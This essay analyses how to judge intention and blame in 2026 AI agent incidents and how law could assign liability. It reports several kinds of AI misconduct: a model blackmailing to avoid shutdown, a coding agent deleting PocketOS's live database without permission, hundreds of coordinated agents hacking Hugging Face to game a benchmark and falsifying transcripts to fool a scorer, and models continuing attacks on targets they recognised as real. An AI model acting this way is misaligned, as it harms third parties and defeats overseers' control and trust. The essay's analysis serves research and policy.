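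Even explicit reasoning needs interpretation. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, models read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some then threatened to expose him. Before making its threat, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote that its best move was to "leverage" his personal situation. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, argues that any court would treat such words from a human extortionist as proof of intent. They are strong evidence that the model chose blackmail as a means, but weaker evidence that it wanted to survive, since it could have been playing the part that the story seemed to require. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport is similarly cautious about an agent's remark "We should not" in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

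### Internal activations

As a model processes text, it produces many numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise the pattern in these numbers that usually accompanies a false statement. They can also steer the model, which means shifting its activations in a chosen direction, and see whether its answer changes. These methods are attractive because a model may write its chain of thought for a reader, but it doesn't produce its activations for one.

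*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) applied steering to a small model that had to choose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios. The aim was to make it accept shutdown more often without changing its answers to other questions. The paper warns that choosing "KEEP" does not demonstrate a motive or an intention. Successful steering would show that certain activations influence the choice, but not whether they represent a goal or just make one word more likely than the other.

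To train a probe to detect intentional deception, researchers need examples that they already know to be intentional. They can create some by telling a model to lie, but the probe may then learn to recognise obedience to that instruction and miss lies the model tells for other reasons. This may be why internal evidence played such a small part in the cases above. Google DeepMind's interpretability team specialises in internal evidence, but it explained the shutdown results using changed instructions and the model's written reasoning. Aditya and Gerson didn't use internal evidence at all.

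### Asking the model

A model's account of itself is the easiest evidence to collect. In 2023, Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires and found that larger models' answers expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals. But a model may act differently from its questionnaire answers when it has to make the choice.

The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. After Kimi K2 Thinking had read the secret number from the file, Aditya and Gerson asked it whether this was a legitimate solution. It said yes about 80% of the time, but never when they presented the conduct as somebody else's. They call this rationalisation. It need not be lying, since people also make excuses for themselves that they would reject from a colleague.

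When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the investors' email, it mentioned protecting investors in every run where it raised the alarm, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical material had changed its behaviour most. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives, it put human rights first, which fits the experimental result much better. Asking for a ranking therefore seems to identify a model's motives better than asking for a list, but the researchers could judge this only because they already had the experimental result.

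### The warning from ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. By scheming they mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want. A chimpanzee named Washoe caused excitement by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs. Nim's longest sequence was sixteen signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange.

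Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research also relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and uses words like "pretending" too freely. They cite a famous story in which GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

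They also describe a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two. They consider this formally equivalent to many scheming experiments, including some in which a model has to finish a task and also shut down. The comparison is fair with respect to motive, and Google DeepMind's results support it. But recommending the wrong dessert doesn't disable anyone's means of control, so the shutdown case can be more dangerous even if its cause is equally mundane.

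People easily read human motives into such cases. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it. Hinton concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Fortune (2026) quotes researchers who suggest that models protecting other models from shutdown may show "something resembling AI solidarity". Freire and colleagues compare finding a mind behind fluent language to seeing faces in clouds. They cite a theory that our ancestors benefited from this kind of mistake, because fleeing from a bush was less harmful than overlooking a predator. Safety researchers could defend some excess suspicion of AI in the same way, but that would justify precautions, not a verdict about intention.

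Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collects several replies. Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, says the researchers set out to produce a shockingly harmful demonstration and kept closing off the model's other options, but that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, says they made clear throughout that it was a stress test. Sören Mindermann, a co-author, thinks the criticisms apply more selectively than a quick reading suggests, and Summerfield and colleagues agree that they don't apply to every study.

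These are good defences of the experiments as searches for possible failures. A single case shows that a model can produce blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would do so or why, which someone judging its intentions needs to know. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, goes further and tells Transformer that scheming requires the model to act of its own volition. That condition is too strict for intention in general, because an employee who blackmails someone on a manager's orders still intends to do it.

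Another reply is to look for incidents outside the laboratory. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared on the social network X. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. This is strong evidence that such behaviour is not confined to contrived tests. It is weaker evidence about intention, because the count includes agents that acted against a user's wishes without concealing anything. Users also tend to post their most striking experiences, so the sample has some of the same problems as anecdotes.

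### Why most alarms may be false

If intentional failures are rare, even a good detector of them will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose that 1% of an agent's failures are intentional, and that a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 failures, it would flag 90 of the 100 intentional ones and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 585 flagged failures, or about 15%, would be intentional.

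The next table shows what happens to that 15% if we change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Flagged failures that are intentional |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The detector catches every intentional failure | 17% |
| The detector flags 0.5% of the rest instead of 5% | 65% |
| 10% of failures are intentional instead of 1% | 67% |
| A second, independent detector of the same quality also flags the failure | 77% |

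Catching more of the intentional failures hardly helps. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, and so does adding a second detector that makes different mistakes. If both detectors read the same chain of thought, one misleading sentence can cause both to make the same mistake. In the worst case, the second detector adds nothing and the figure stays at 15%.

These numbers are invented, and we don't have real ones to replace them. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that researchers find worrying behaviour by deliberately searching for it, which leaves its frequency in ordinary use unclear. The right starting figure also depends on the kind of failure. Even before any detector is run, a bug that happens to disable an agent's own monitor deserves more suspicion than a bug in a website's colour scheme. A flag with a 15% chance of being right is a good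 reason to investigate an agent, but not enough to declare it guilty.

### Whether outcomes are easier to establish

Outcomes look much easier to establish once somebody notices that something is wrong, since anyone can check whether a customer's records still exist. But Chiappetta and Mahari point out that their imaginary contract-drafting assistant might insert a clause that disadvantages a client without anyone detecting it immediately. The contract would look finished, and the lawyer would be satisfied.

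Public records of harm are also incomplete. Shaffer Shane and colleagues explain that AI incident databases rely heavily on news reports, which favour novel and emotive stories and serious measurable harm such as a death. A report can take months to reach a database. Their own method is faster, but it can't find incidents that users didn't notice or didn't post. Sometimes the public depends on the organisation involved to disclose an incident. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed unauthorised access to the code-hosting site GitHub during its tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

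Near misses leave even less to record. When an agent tries to delete a locked folder, the folder is still there, and probably nobody checks the log. Biyani and colleagues' benchmark tests produced hundreds of non-compliant responses but caused no damage, because the researchers never executed the models' commands.

If harm does occur, people may disagree about what caused it. Suppose the client in the contract example loses money two years later, when prices fall and the other side enforces the clause. The assistant wrote the clause, the lawyer approved it, and the client might have lost money under any contract available at the time. To say how much the clause cost the client, we have to work out what would have happened without it. This counterfactual is in one respect harder to test than the one about intention, because nobody can rerun two years of business, whereas Google DeepMind could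 run Gemini 1,000 times under each set of instructions.

Intention can also be harder to establish when harm appears late. If an agent deletes an old backup in January and the main disk fails in November, anyone judging by outcome in February would find nothing wrong. By November, the company may have replaced the model and discarded the logs, making it too late to find out what the agent had been trying to do.

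## How do the standards judge two AI incidents of 2026?

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for rental businesses. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first incident looks careless and the second deliberate, and both left some record of what the agents were trying to do.

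The older standards have to be extended to cover these cases. Buddhists and Jains wrote their rules for people, the most detailed rules are about killing, and criminal courts don't try AI models. The verdicts here are therefore on a hypothetical person who did what the agents did, with functional intention substituted for cetana and mens rea, and lost records or stolen data substituted for injury.

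### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the first-hand account by Crane, who founded PocketOS and wrote it about thirty hours after the deletion.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April, it was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, and Crane didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the agent deleted both in nine seconds.

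On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and hadn't checked. It quoted one of its rules, which was never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, so the rule didn't strictly cover deleting a storage volume. But the agent wrote that deleting a database was far worse than one of the commands the rule named.

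Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in a company blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated". Railway recovered all the data. It also changed its system so that deletions ordered by a program take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions made by people on its website already did. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular uses. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, read the post as an apparent admission that Railway was partly to blame.

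### Whether the agent was careless or reckless

If the agent's explanation is true, it intended to delete a volume, but destroying the live database was not part of its plan. In this respect it resembles the agent in the careless deletion, which wiped a customer's records along with some temporary files. But that agent had been told to clear space. This one would have overstepped its permission even if the volume had held only test data, and it did so on purpose. A narrow intention standard therefore clears it of destroying the database but not of deleting the volume without asking.

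The closest Buddhist ruling concerns a monk who sat on a bench without checking it and crushed a boy. Under that ruling, the agent's act would be a minor offence. The closest Jain case is probably the archer who accidentally hits a deer and still acquires some karma. Later Jains would add that the agent's carelessness (pramada) would have been a fault even if nobody had lost a booking.

A lawyer would want to know whether the agent noticed the danger. It was reckless if it realised that the volume might be shared with the live system and carried on, but at most negligent if it never considered the possibility. Its own explanation supports both readings. "I guessed" suggests that it knew it was unsure, while "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it" suggests that it wasn't thinking about the risk at all. The explanation is also weak evidence of what the agent was doing at the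 time, because a model wrote it afterwards for a user who wanted to know what had gone wrong.

So the agent took too little care under all the standards, but they differ on how serious that is when the agent meant no harm to the live data. Crane's account doesn't include the agent's reasoning just before it gave the command. If that reasoning identified the volume as live, this would be a deliberate deletion under every standard that considers state of mind. An investigator could rerun the job with the volume clearly labelled as live and see whether the agent still deletes it.

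The outcome improved after the event, when Railway recovered the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, bases its label on the direct harm to the company and its customers. On the Saturday, that harm appeared to include the loss of three months of bookings. After the recovery, it was limited to an outage and a great deal of emergency work. Someone judging only by outcome would have to soften the verdict, although the agent had done nothing to help and had no apparent reason to expect a rescue. The recovery is a good reason for Crane to ask for less compensation, but not to think better of the agent.

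### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident began with a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from each other and the internet.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others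 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off for the test.

The break-in did real harm, though less than it could have. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models the public uses. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

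### What the agents wanted

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. The investigators think the main motive was slightly different, and that the agents hoped to learn more at Hugging Face about how their flags would be checked. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting to communicate. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and concluded that a scorer would read each run's transcript and reject any flag the agent had obtained in the wrong way.

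Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour, 97 showed interest in how the test was scored, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted access or credentials that might be useful more generally, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls looking up solutions a primary driver. It hardly matters for blame which account is right, since in both the agents broke into another company's systems to cheat.

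The agents don't seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In Duff's terms, the agents intended to get in, because that was their means of learning about the scorer, while the cost of cleaning up was a side effect. There is also evidence from something like the counterfactual test. An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it was supposed to attack, and apparently lost interest when other agents found no connection.

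### What the agents knew

Fortune's July report also stated that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read make this hard to believe. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test.

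Ethical doubts sometimes changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, calling the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would be manipulating a real person. OpenAI found others that withdrew. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. The investigators found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none did.

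This is worse than anything in the PocketOS record. An agent that writes that it has no permission and then goes ahead has thought about permission, while one that never mentions it may have failed to think about it.

### What counts in mitigation

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. This design flaw was unintentional. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

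OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and influence from other agents' messages all at once. In later tests, giving a model the instructions and software setup of OpenAI's ordinary products could make it over a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside the task.

An impossible exam helps explain why someone cheats, but it doesn't justify breaking into an unrelated company. The agents also couldn't claim they were avoiding a greater harm, since failing a benchmark is less harmful than a break-in. Calling the behaviour an "outlier" describes how often to expect it, not how bad it was. The word is also an odd fit for something 700 agents did. But most of them were copies of one model in much the same situation, so it may be fairer to treat their actions as one bad decision repeated hundreds of times than as 700 separate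 ones.

Pressure from other agents is sometimes a better excuse. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because the user had not asked for harm to anyone outside the test. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. A person who honestly mistook a colleague's order for permission would be less to blame, but this excuse is weaker if the person had just explained why the colleague can't give that permission.

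There is a strong case for blaming OpenAI under a standard of care, though its failures don't change what the agents knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym test, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the chains of thought in these tests. It believes its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

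### Deceiving a scorer that did not exist

The agents were also trying to make their transcripts look as if they had earned their flags properly. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% managed to falsify something, always as a small test. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were almost always trying to deceive the automated scorer, and very rarely a human reader.

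But Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented the transcript check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already worked out. OpenAI calls the effort "a failed metagame", meaning that the agents were trying to beat the test as they imagined it and gained nothing from doing so.

The attempted deception closely resembles the case of the man who roasts a gourd, believing it is a baby. Judged by its outcome, it was harmless, since there was no scorer to mislead. The Buddhist commentators would find a bad intention but not a completed act. Later Jains would still call it a fault, and under the Model Penal Code it would be an attempt.

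The comparison is limited because the man with the gourd hurts nobody, while the agents attacked a real company to learn about their imaginary scorer.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases of the opposite mistake. Claude models attacked real organisations after their instructions had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Their mistake resembles that of someone who roasts a baby believing it is a gourd. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, and anyone judging by intention would largely excuse what it had done up to then. Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real, but carried on.

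Claude Mythos 5 is harder to judge. It wrote that publishing harmful software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. A court might call this wilful blindness. Ardraka, the Jain who argued with the Buddhists about the baby, doubted that anyone could honestly make such a mistake. Anthropic's view is close to his. It thinks a human participant would probably have realised from the lengths Mythos 5 had to go to that this was no longer just an exercise.

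### The verdicts side by side

The table compares the verdicts on the deletion, the break-in and the attempt to fool the scorer. The legal row gives the state of mind a prosecutor might try to prove against a person, not a specific offence.

| Standard | PocketOS deletion | Break-in at Hugging Face | Attempt to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention alone | Condemned for deleting without permission, but not for destroying live data | Condemned | Condemned |
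| Outcome alone | Condemned, though less after the recovery | Condemned | Nothing to condemn |
| Buddhist monastic code | Minor offence, for not checking | Deliberate and completed | Bad intention, but not completed |
| Later Jain doctrine | Violence through carelessness | Violence, and worse for being intended | Violence, at least in thought |
| Criminal law | Negligence or recklessness | Purpose | Attempt |

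The break-in is wrong under all the standards, but they differ on its side effects. Hugging Face's staff had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which any competent intruder would expect. The Buddhist ruling on the monks who burned the forest grove suggests that this harm might not count against the agents, because they weren't aiming at it. Jains would count it. A criminal court would probably say that the intruder caused it knowingly.

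The standards also differ on the agents that didn't join the break-in. About 500 of these used the message board, and some may have posted tools or ideas that the attackers used. A Jain monk who cheered the attackers on would have broken his vow not to approve of harm. American law would probably not treat an agent as an accomplice if it shared a tool for some other purpose before anyone proposed attacking Hugging Face.

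We don't know how many of the 700 attackers knew they had no permission, because the investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. If most of the others thought the attack was an authorised part of the test, they would be closer to the Claude models that believed they were in a simulation, and they would deserve much less blame under an intention standard. The quotations make this unlikely, but they are a selection and may not be representative.

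An AI model also did much of the selecting, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They had no time to check its classification of the 100 agents' motives in detail, and they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them, though they didn't notice it lying. They worry that its summaries were too charitable to the agents. Researchers could check this by having a model from another company repeat the analysis and having people read a random sample of the attackers' transcripts in full.

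## Who answers in law for harm that no person intended?

Suppose a hotel's bookkeeper asks an AI agent why its laundry company's bills have gone up. The agent finds a password for the company's accounting system in an old email, logs in, and copies the prices that other hotels pay. The company notices the login, shuts the system down for two days, and spends $30,000 on an investigation. Nobody at the hotel asked for any of this, and the agent's developer had trained it not to use passwords it came across.

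If the bookkeeper had logged in herself, she could have faced criminal charges. But an AI model isn't a legal person, so nobody can prosecute or sue it, and none of the people behind it intended the login. Scholars call this a responsibility gap. Mukherjee and Chang cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the maker of a machine that learns may be unable to predict what it will do. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. Weil thinks that if an agent did something we would prosecute a person for, it might turn out that "no one could be liable under current law".

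### Where the gap is widest

The gap is widest in criminal law. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The bookkeeper didn't know there had been any access. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Derek Johnson (2026) interviewed Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department. Bailey said he would not rely on the law as now worded to bring charges over AI break-ins.

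Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September 2026 to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face break-in. The result, he said, would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The substitution shows how bad the conduct was, but it also adds a guilty mind, which is missing from the actual case. A court could hold the company responsible for an employee's guilty mind. Ohm himself thinks the hacking laws are badly suited to AI agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

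Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who also spoke to Derek Johnson, thinks only the first company whose agents broke into someone's systems could say it didn't know they might. Kajunju would call any later break-in at least "knowing". This argument is stronger when agents carry out many tasks. If an agent uses a stray password once in 2,000 tasks and performs a million tasks a week, its developer can be practically certain of about 500 intrusions a week.

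But a car manufacturer can be equally certain that some of its cars will kill people, and we don't call it a murderer, because it has a good reason to sell cars and doesn't know who will die. Knowing that intrusions will happen at some rate is closer to recklessness, and counts as recklessness only if the risk was unjustifiable. The hacking law also seems to require knowledge of a particular unauthorised login, not just of the rate of intrusions.

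The gap is narrower in civil law. The laundry could sue the hotel or the developer for negligence without proving that anyone intended the login. It would still have to show what the defendant should have done differently, and the best evidence of that is probably in the developer's private test records. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are most of what the laundry has suffered.

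The laundry might instead argue that the hotel must answer for its agent as it would for an employee. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But the employee must have committed a wrong, and breaking into a computer system usually counts as one only if it was done with intention or knowledge. If a court doesn't recognise either in an AI agent, there is no wrong for the hotel to answer for.

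Using several agents makes this worse. In an example from Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction and had no practical way to supervise the ScraperBots. The developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

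### Objective standards for makers and users

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued that AI programs are like agents that create risks for other people but have no intentions. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by having a program do the work. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold the people who design, deploy and use these programs to objective standards that don't require proof of intention, such as a duty of reasonable care or strict liability.

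Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. An American politician who sues a newspaper for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the paper knew its story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Nobody can prove this of a language model whose output falsely accuses the politician of a crime. Ayres and Balkin point out that the malice rule exists to keep people from being afraid to discuss public affairs, and a program can't be afraid. They would compare the model to a defective product and ask whether the companies that made and sold it had taken steps such as filtering its answers.

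In copyright, they would treat the company's practices as fair use if it had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement across all its outputs, even if the model sometimes copied somebody's work. In the laundry case, this approach would give the developer's overall record more weight than the single login. A developer that had reduced such logins from one in 2,000 tasks to one in a million might have a complete defense.

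Ayres and Balkin also mention that the law can presume people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This presumption would help the laundry in a civil claim, but prosecutors can't rely on it after *Sandstrom v. Montana*.

Their approach fits the laundry case well because it relies on facts people can investigate, such as the hotel's decision to give the agent access to its whole mailbox. But it discards some useful evidence. An agent that logs in by following a broken link and one that searches 4,000 emails for a password both create risks, but the search is much better evidence of what the developer should have noticed in testing.

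### The agent's conduct as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang would use that evidence. Their proposal, "operational agency", substitutes three features of an AI system for what courts look for in people. How the system pursues goals stands in for intent, its ability to predict results stands in for foresight, and its safety design stands in for care. An investigator then draws a graph of how the people and AI systems affected one another, and uses it to divide the blame among the developer, the deployer and the user, but never the system itself.

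In the laundry case, the investigator would ask whether the agent had been searching for a way in, whether it could predict that the laundry would object, and whether anything in its design should have stopped it from using the password. If the agent had searched for a password and recognised that it had no permission, and nothing had stopped it, that would count against whoever was responsible for the safeguards.

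Mukherjee and Chang call operational agency a legal fiction and compare it to older ones. Under Roman law, a slave wasn't a legal person but could run a business with a fund that the master provided. The master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund. A similar rule for agents could make the hotel pay in full for anything it had told the agent to do and up to a fixed sum for everything else. That would give the laundry some compensation without exposing a small hotel to unlimited claims.

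It is hard to infer people's intentions from the behavior of an AI agent they built. Customers want agents that pursue goals persistently, so building one doesn't show bad intention. The safety design is better evidence of fault because somebody decided what to include. If goal-directedness is used as a substitute for intent, investigators will still have to find out which goal the agent was pursuing, which is often hard even with access to the model.

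Gervais and Nay go further in *The Phantom Agent* and would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. They argue that intent in law has always been partly a tool for deciding who bears a loss. For example, a person who signs a contract as a private joke can be bound by it if the other side reasonably took it seriously. They don't want AI systems to become legal persons. The agent's conduct would count as intentional only so that a court could attribute it to the hotel or the developer. This would supply the wrong missing from the laundry's claim against the hotel as an employer.

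They list five factors for courts to consider:

- whether the system chose its own means
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design led people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- whether it was working in a risky setting, such as healthcare

The first two factors fit the agent that searched for a password, and they resemble functional intention. The others have little to do with an agent's aims. This approach makes a system more likely to count as acting intentionally when nobody can explain its behaviour, although we then have less idea what it was aiming at. Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct might be intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial. That is reasonable for a rule about who pays, but calling it "intentionality" could mislead jurors, who will probably take the word in its ordinary sense.

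Gervais and Nay also used two experiments to show what companies can now be expected to know. In 50 trials, agents met repeated failures, and none abandoned its objective. Some switched programming languages to get around the problem. In 100 negotiations, agents invented budget limits and costs. An AI coding tool designed and ran these experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, so they need repeating. But if the results hold up, a company that sends such an agent to negotiate can foresee that it may bluff.

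This matters for recklessness. Gervais and Nay would have prosecutors look for it in the decision to release an agent rather than at the moment of harm. If the company had deliberately avoided testing the agent under pressure, a court might call that wilful blindness. Legislatures could also make it an offence to release a badly controlled agent into a high-risk setting, even if no harm followed. Yet Gervais and Nay want to keep criminal law as a last resort, because stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far would discredit it.

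### Tracing the harm to design choices

Hilbert thinks the chain of human intentions never had a gap. Somebody chose what the system would optimise, somebody chose its training data, and so on down to the person who typed the instruction. Hilbert divides these choices into five layers, which the table applies to the laundry.

| Layer | What people chose |
|---|---|
| Objective | The developer rewarded the model for completing tasks |
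| Training | The developer trained it not to use stray passwords, but tested this only briefly |
| Deployment | The hotel gave it the whole mailbox and open access to the internet |
| Use | The bookkeeper asked about the laundry's bills |
| Oversight | Nobody at the hotel read the agent's log until the laundry complained |

For each person or company involved, a court would ask whether the choice was theirs, whether it led to a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the responsibility they should bear. The bookkeeper would probably owe nothing. The developer and the hotel would split the $30,000, and the developer would owe more if its tests had shown the problem and it had kept quiet.

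Hilbert applies the same reasoning to the Hugging Face break-in, where the operator had switched off safety controls and given the model only the goal of scoring well. Responsibility is unusually easy to assign there because OpenAI developed the models, deployed them and set the task. The laundry case is harder because the hotel can blame the developer's training and the developer can blame the hotel's mailbox settings.

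The chain of intentions exists, but it proves less than Hilbert suggests. Every car crash also follows from the intentional choices of engineers, salespeople and drivers, so we can use such a chain to decide whom to investigate, but not to establish who was at fault. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they take to their ends, but the agent, not the bookkeeper, chose the login as a means. Hilbert decides how much each party should answer for mostly by what that party knew or should have known. In practice this is close to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin defend, although they start by saying that AI has no intentions and Hilbert starts by finding human intentions everywhere.

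Hilbert's proposals for dividing and proving responsibility may be more useful than the principle. American law on polluted land can make each polluter liable for its share, and a polluter that wants a smaller share must prove it should have one. Hilbert suggests a similar rule for AI systems built by several companies. Courts could also presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and let the company prove that it had taken adequate care. The laundry would then not lose its case simply because the developer's test records were private.

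### Paying for harm despite taking care

Weil and other supporters of strict liability would make developers pay for some harms even if they had been careful. The common law already does this for dangerous animals. The keeper of a tiger is liable if it mauls someone, however good the cage was, while a dog's owner is traditionally liable without proof of carelessness only if they knew the dog was dangerous. Kajunju's argument about the first break-in treats developers like dog owners, whereas strict liability would make them liable even for the first harm, as tiger keepers are.

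An invented example illustrates the economic case for strict liability. Suppose a developer's agents would cause 100 intrusions a year, each costing the victim $30,000. Testing that costs $1 million would prevent 80 of them and save victims $2.4 million, so a court would probably consider it negligent to skip the tests. If the developer runs them, it owes nothing under a negligence standard, and the victims of the remaining 20 intrusions bear $600,000 in losses.

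Suppose one of the developer's engineers thinks of a further fix that costs $200,000 and would prevent 15 of those 20. If nobody outside the company knows about the fix, no court will call the company negligent for leaving it out. Under strict liability, the company has a reason to pay for the fix because it would save $450,000 in compensation. This argument for strict liability is especially strong for AI, because developers know far more than courts do about which precautions might work.

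The approaches differ most when the developer has been careful, as this table shows.

| Approach | If the developer ignored clear warnings from its tests | If everyone took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law, as Bailey reads it | Probably no conviction | No conviction |
| Ayres and Balkin, using a duty of care | Developer pays | Laundry bears the loss |
| Mukherjee and Chang | Developer pays, with the agent's design as evidence | Laundry probably bears the loss |
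| Gervais and Nay, treating the hotel as an employer | Hotel pays, and perhaps the developer | Hotel pays |
| Hilbert | Developer pays most | Laundry probably bears the loss |
| Strict liability for developers | Developer pays | Developer pays |

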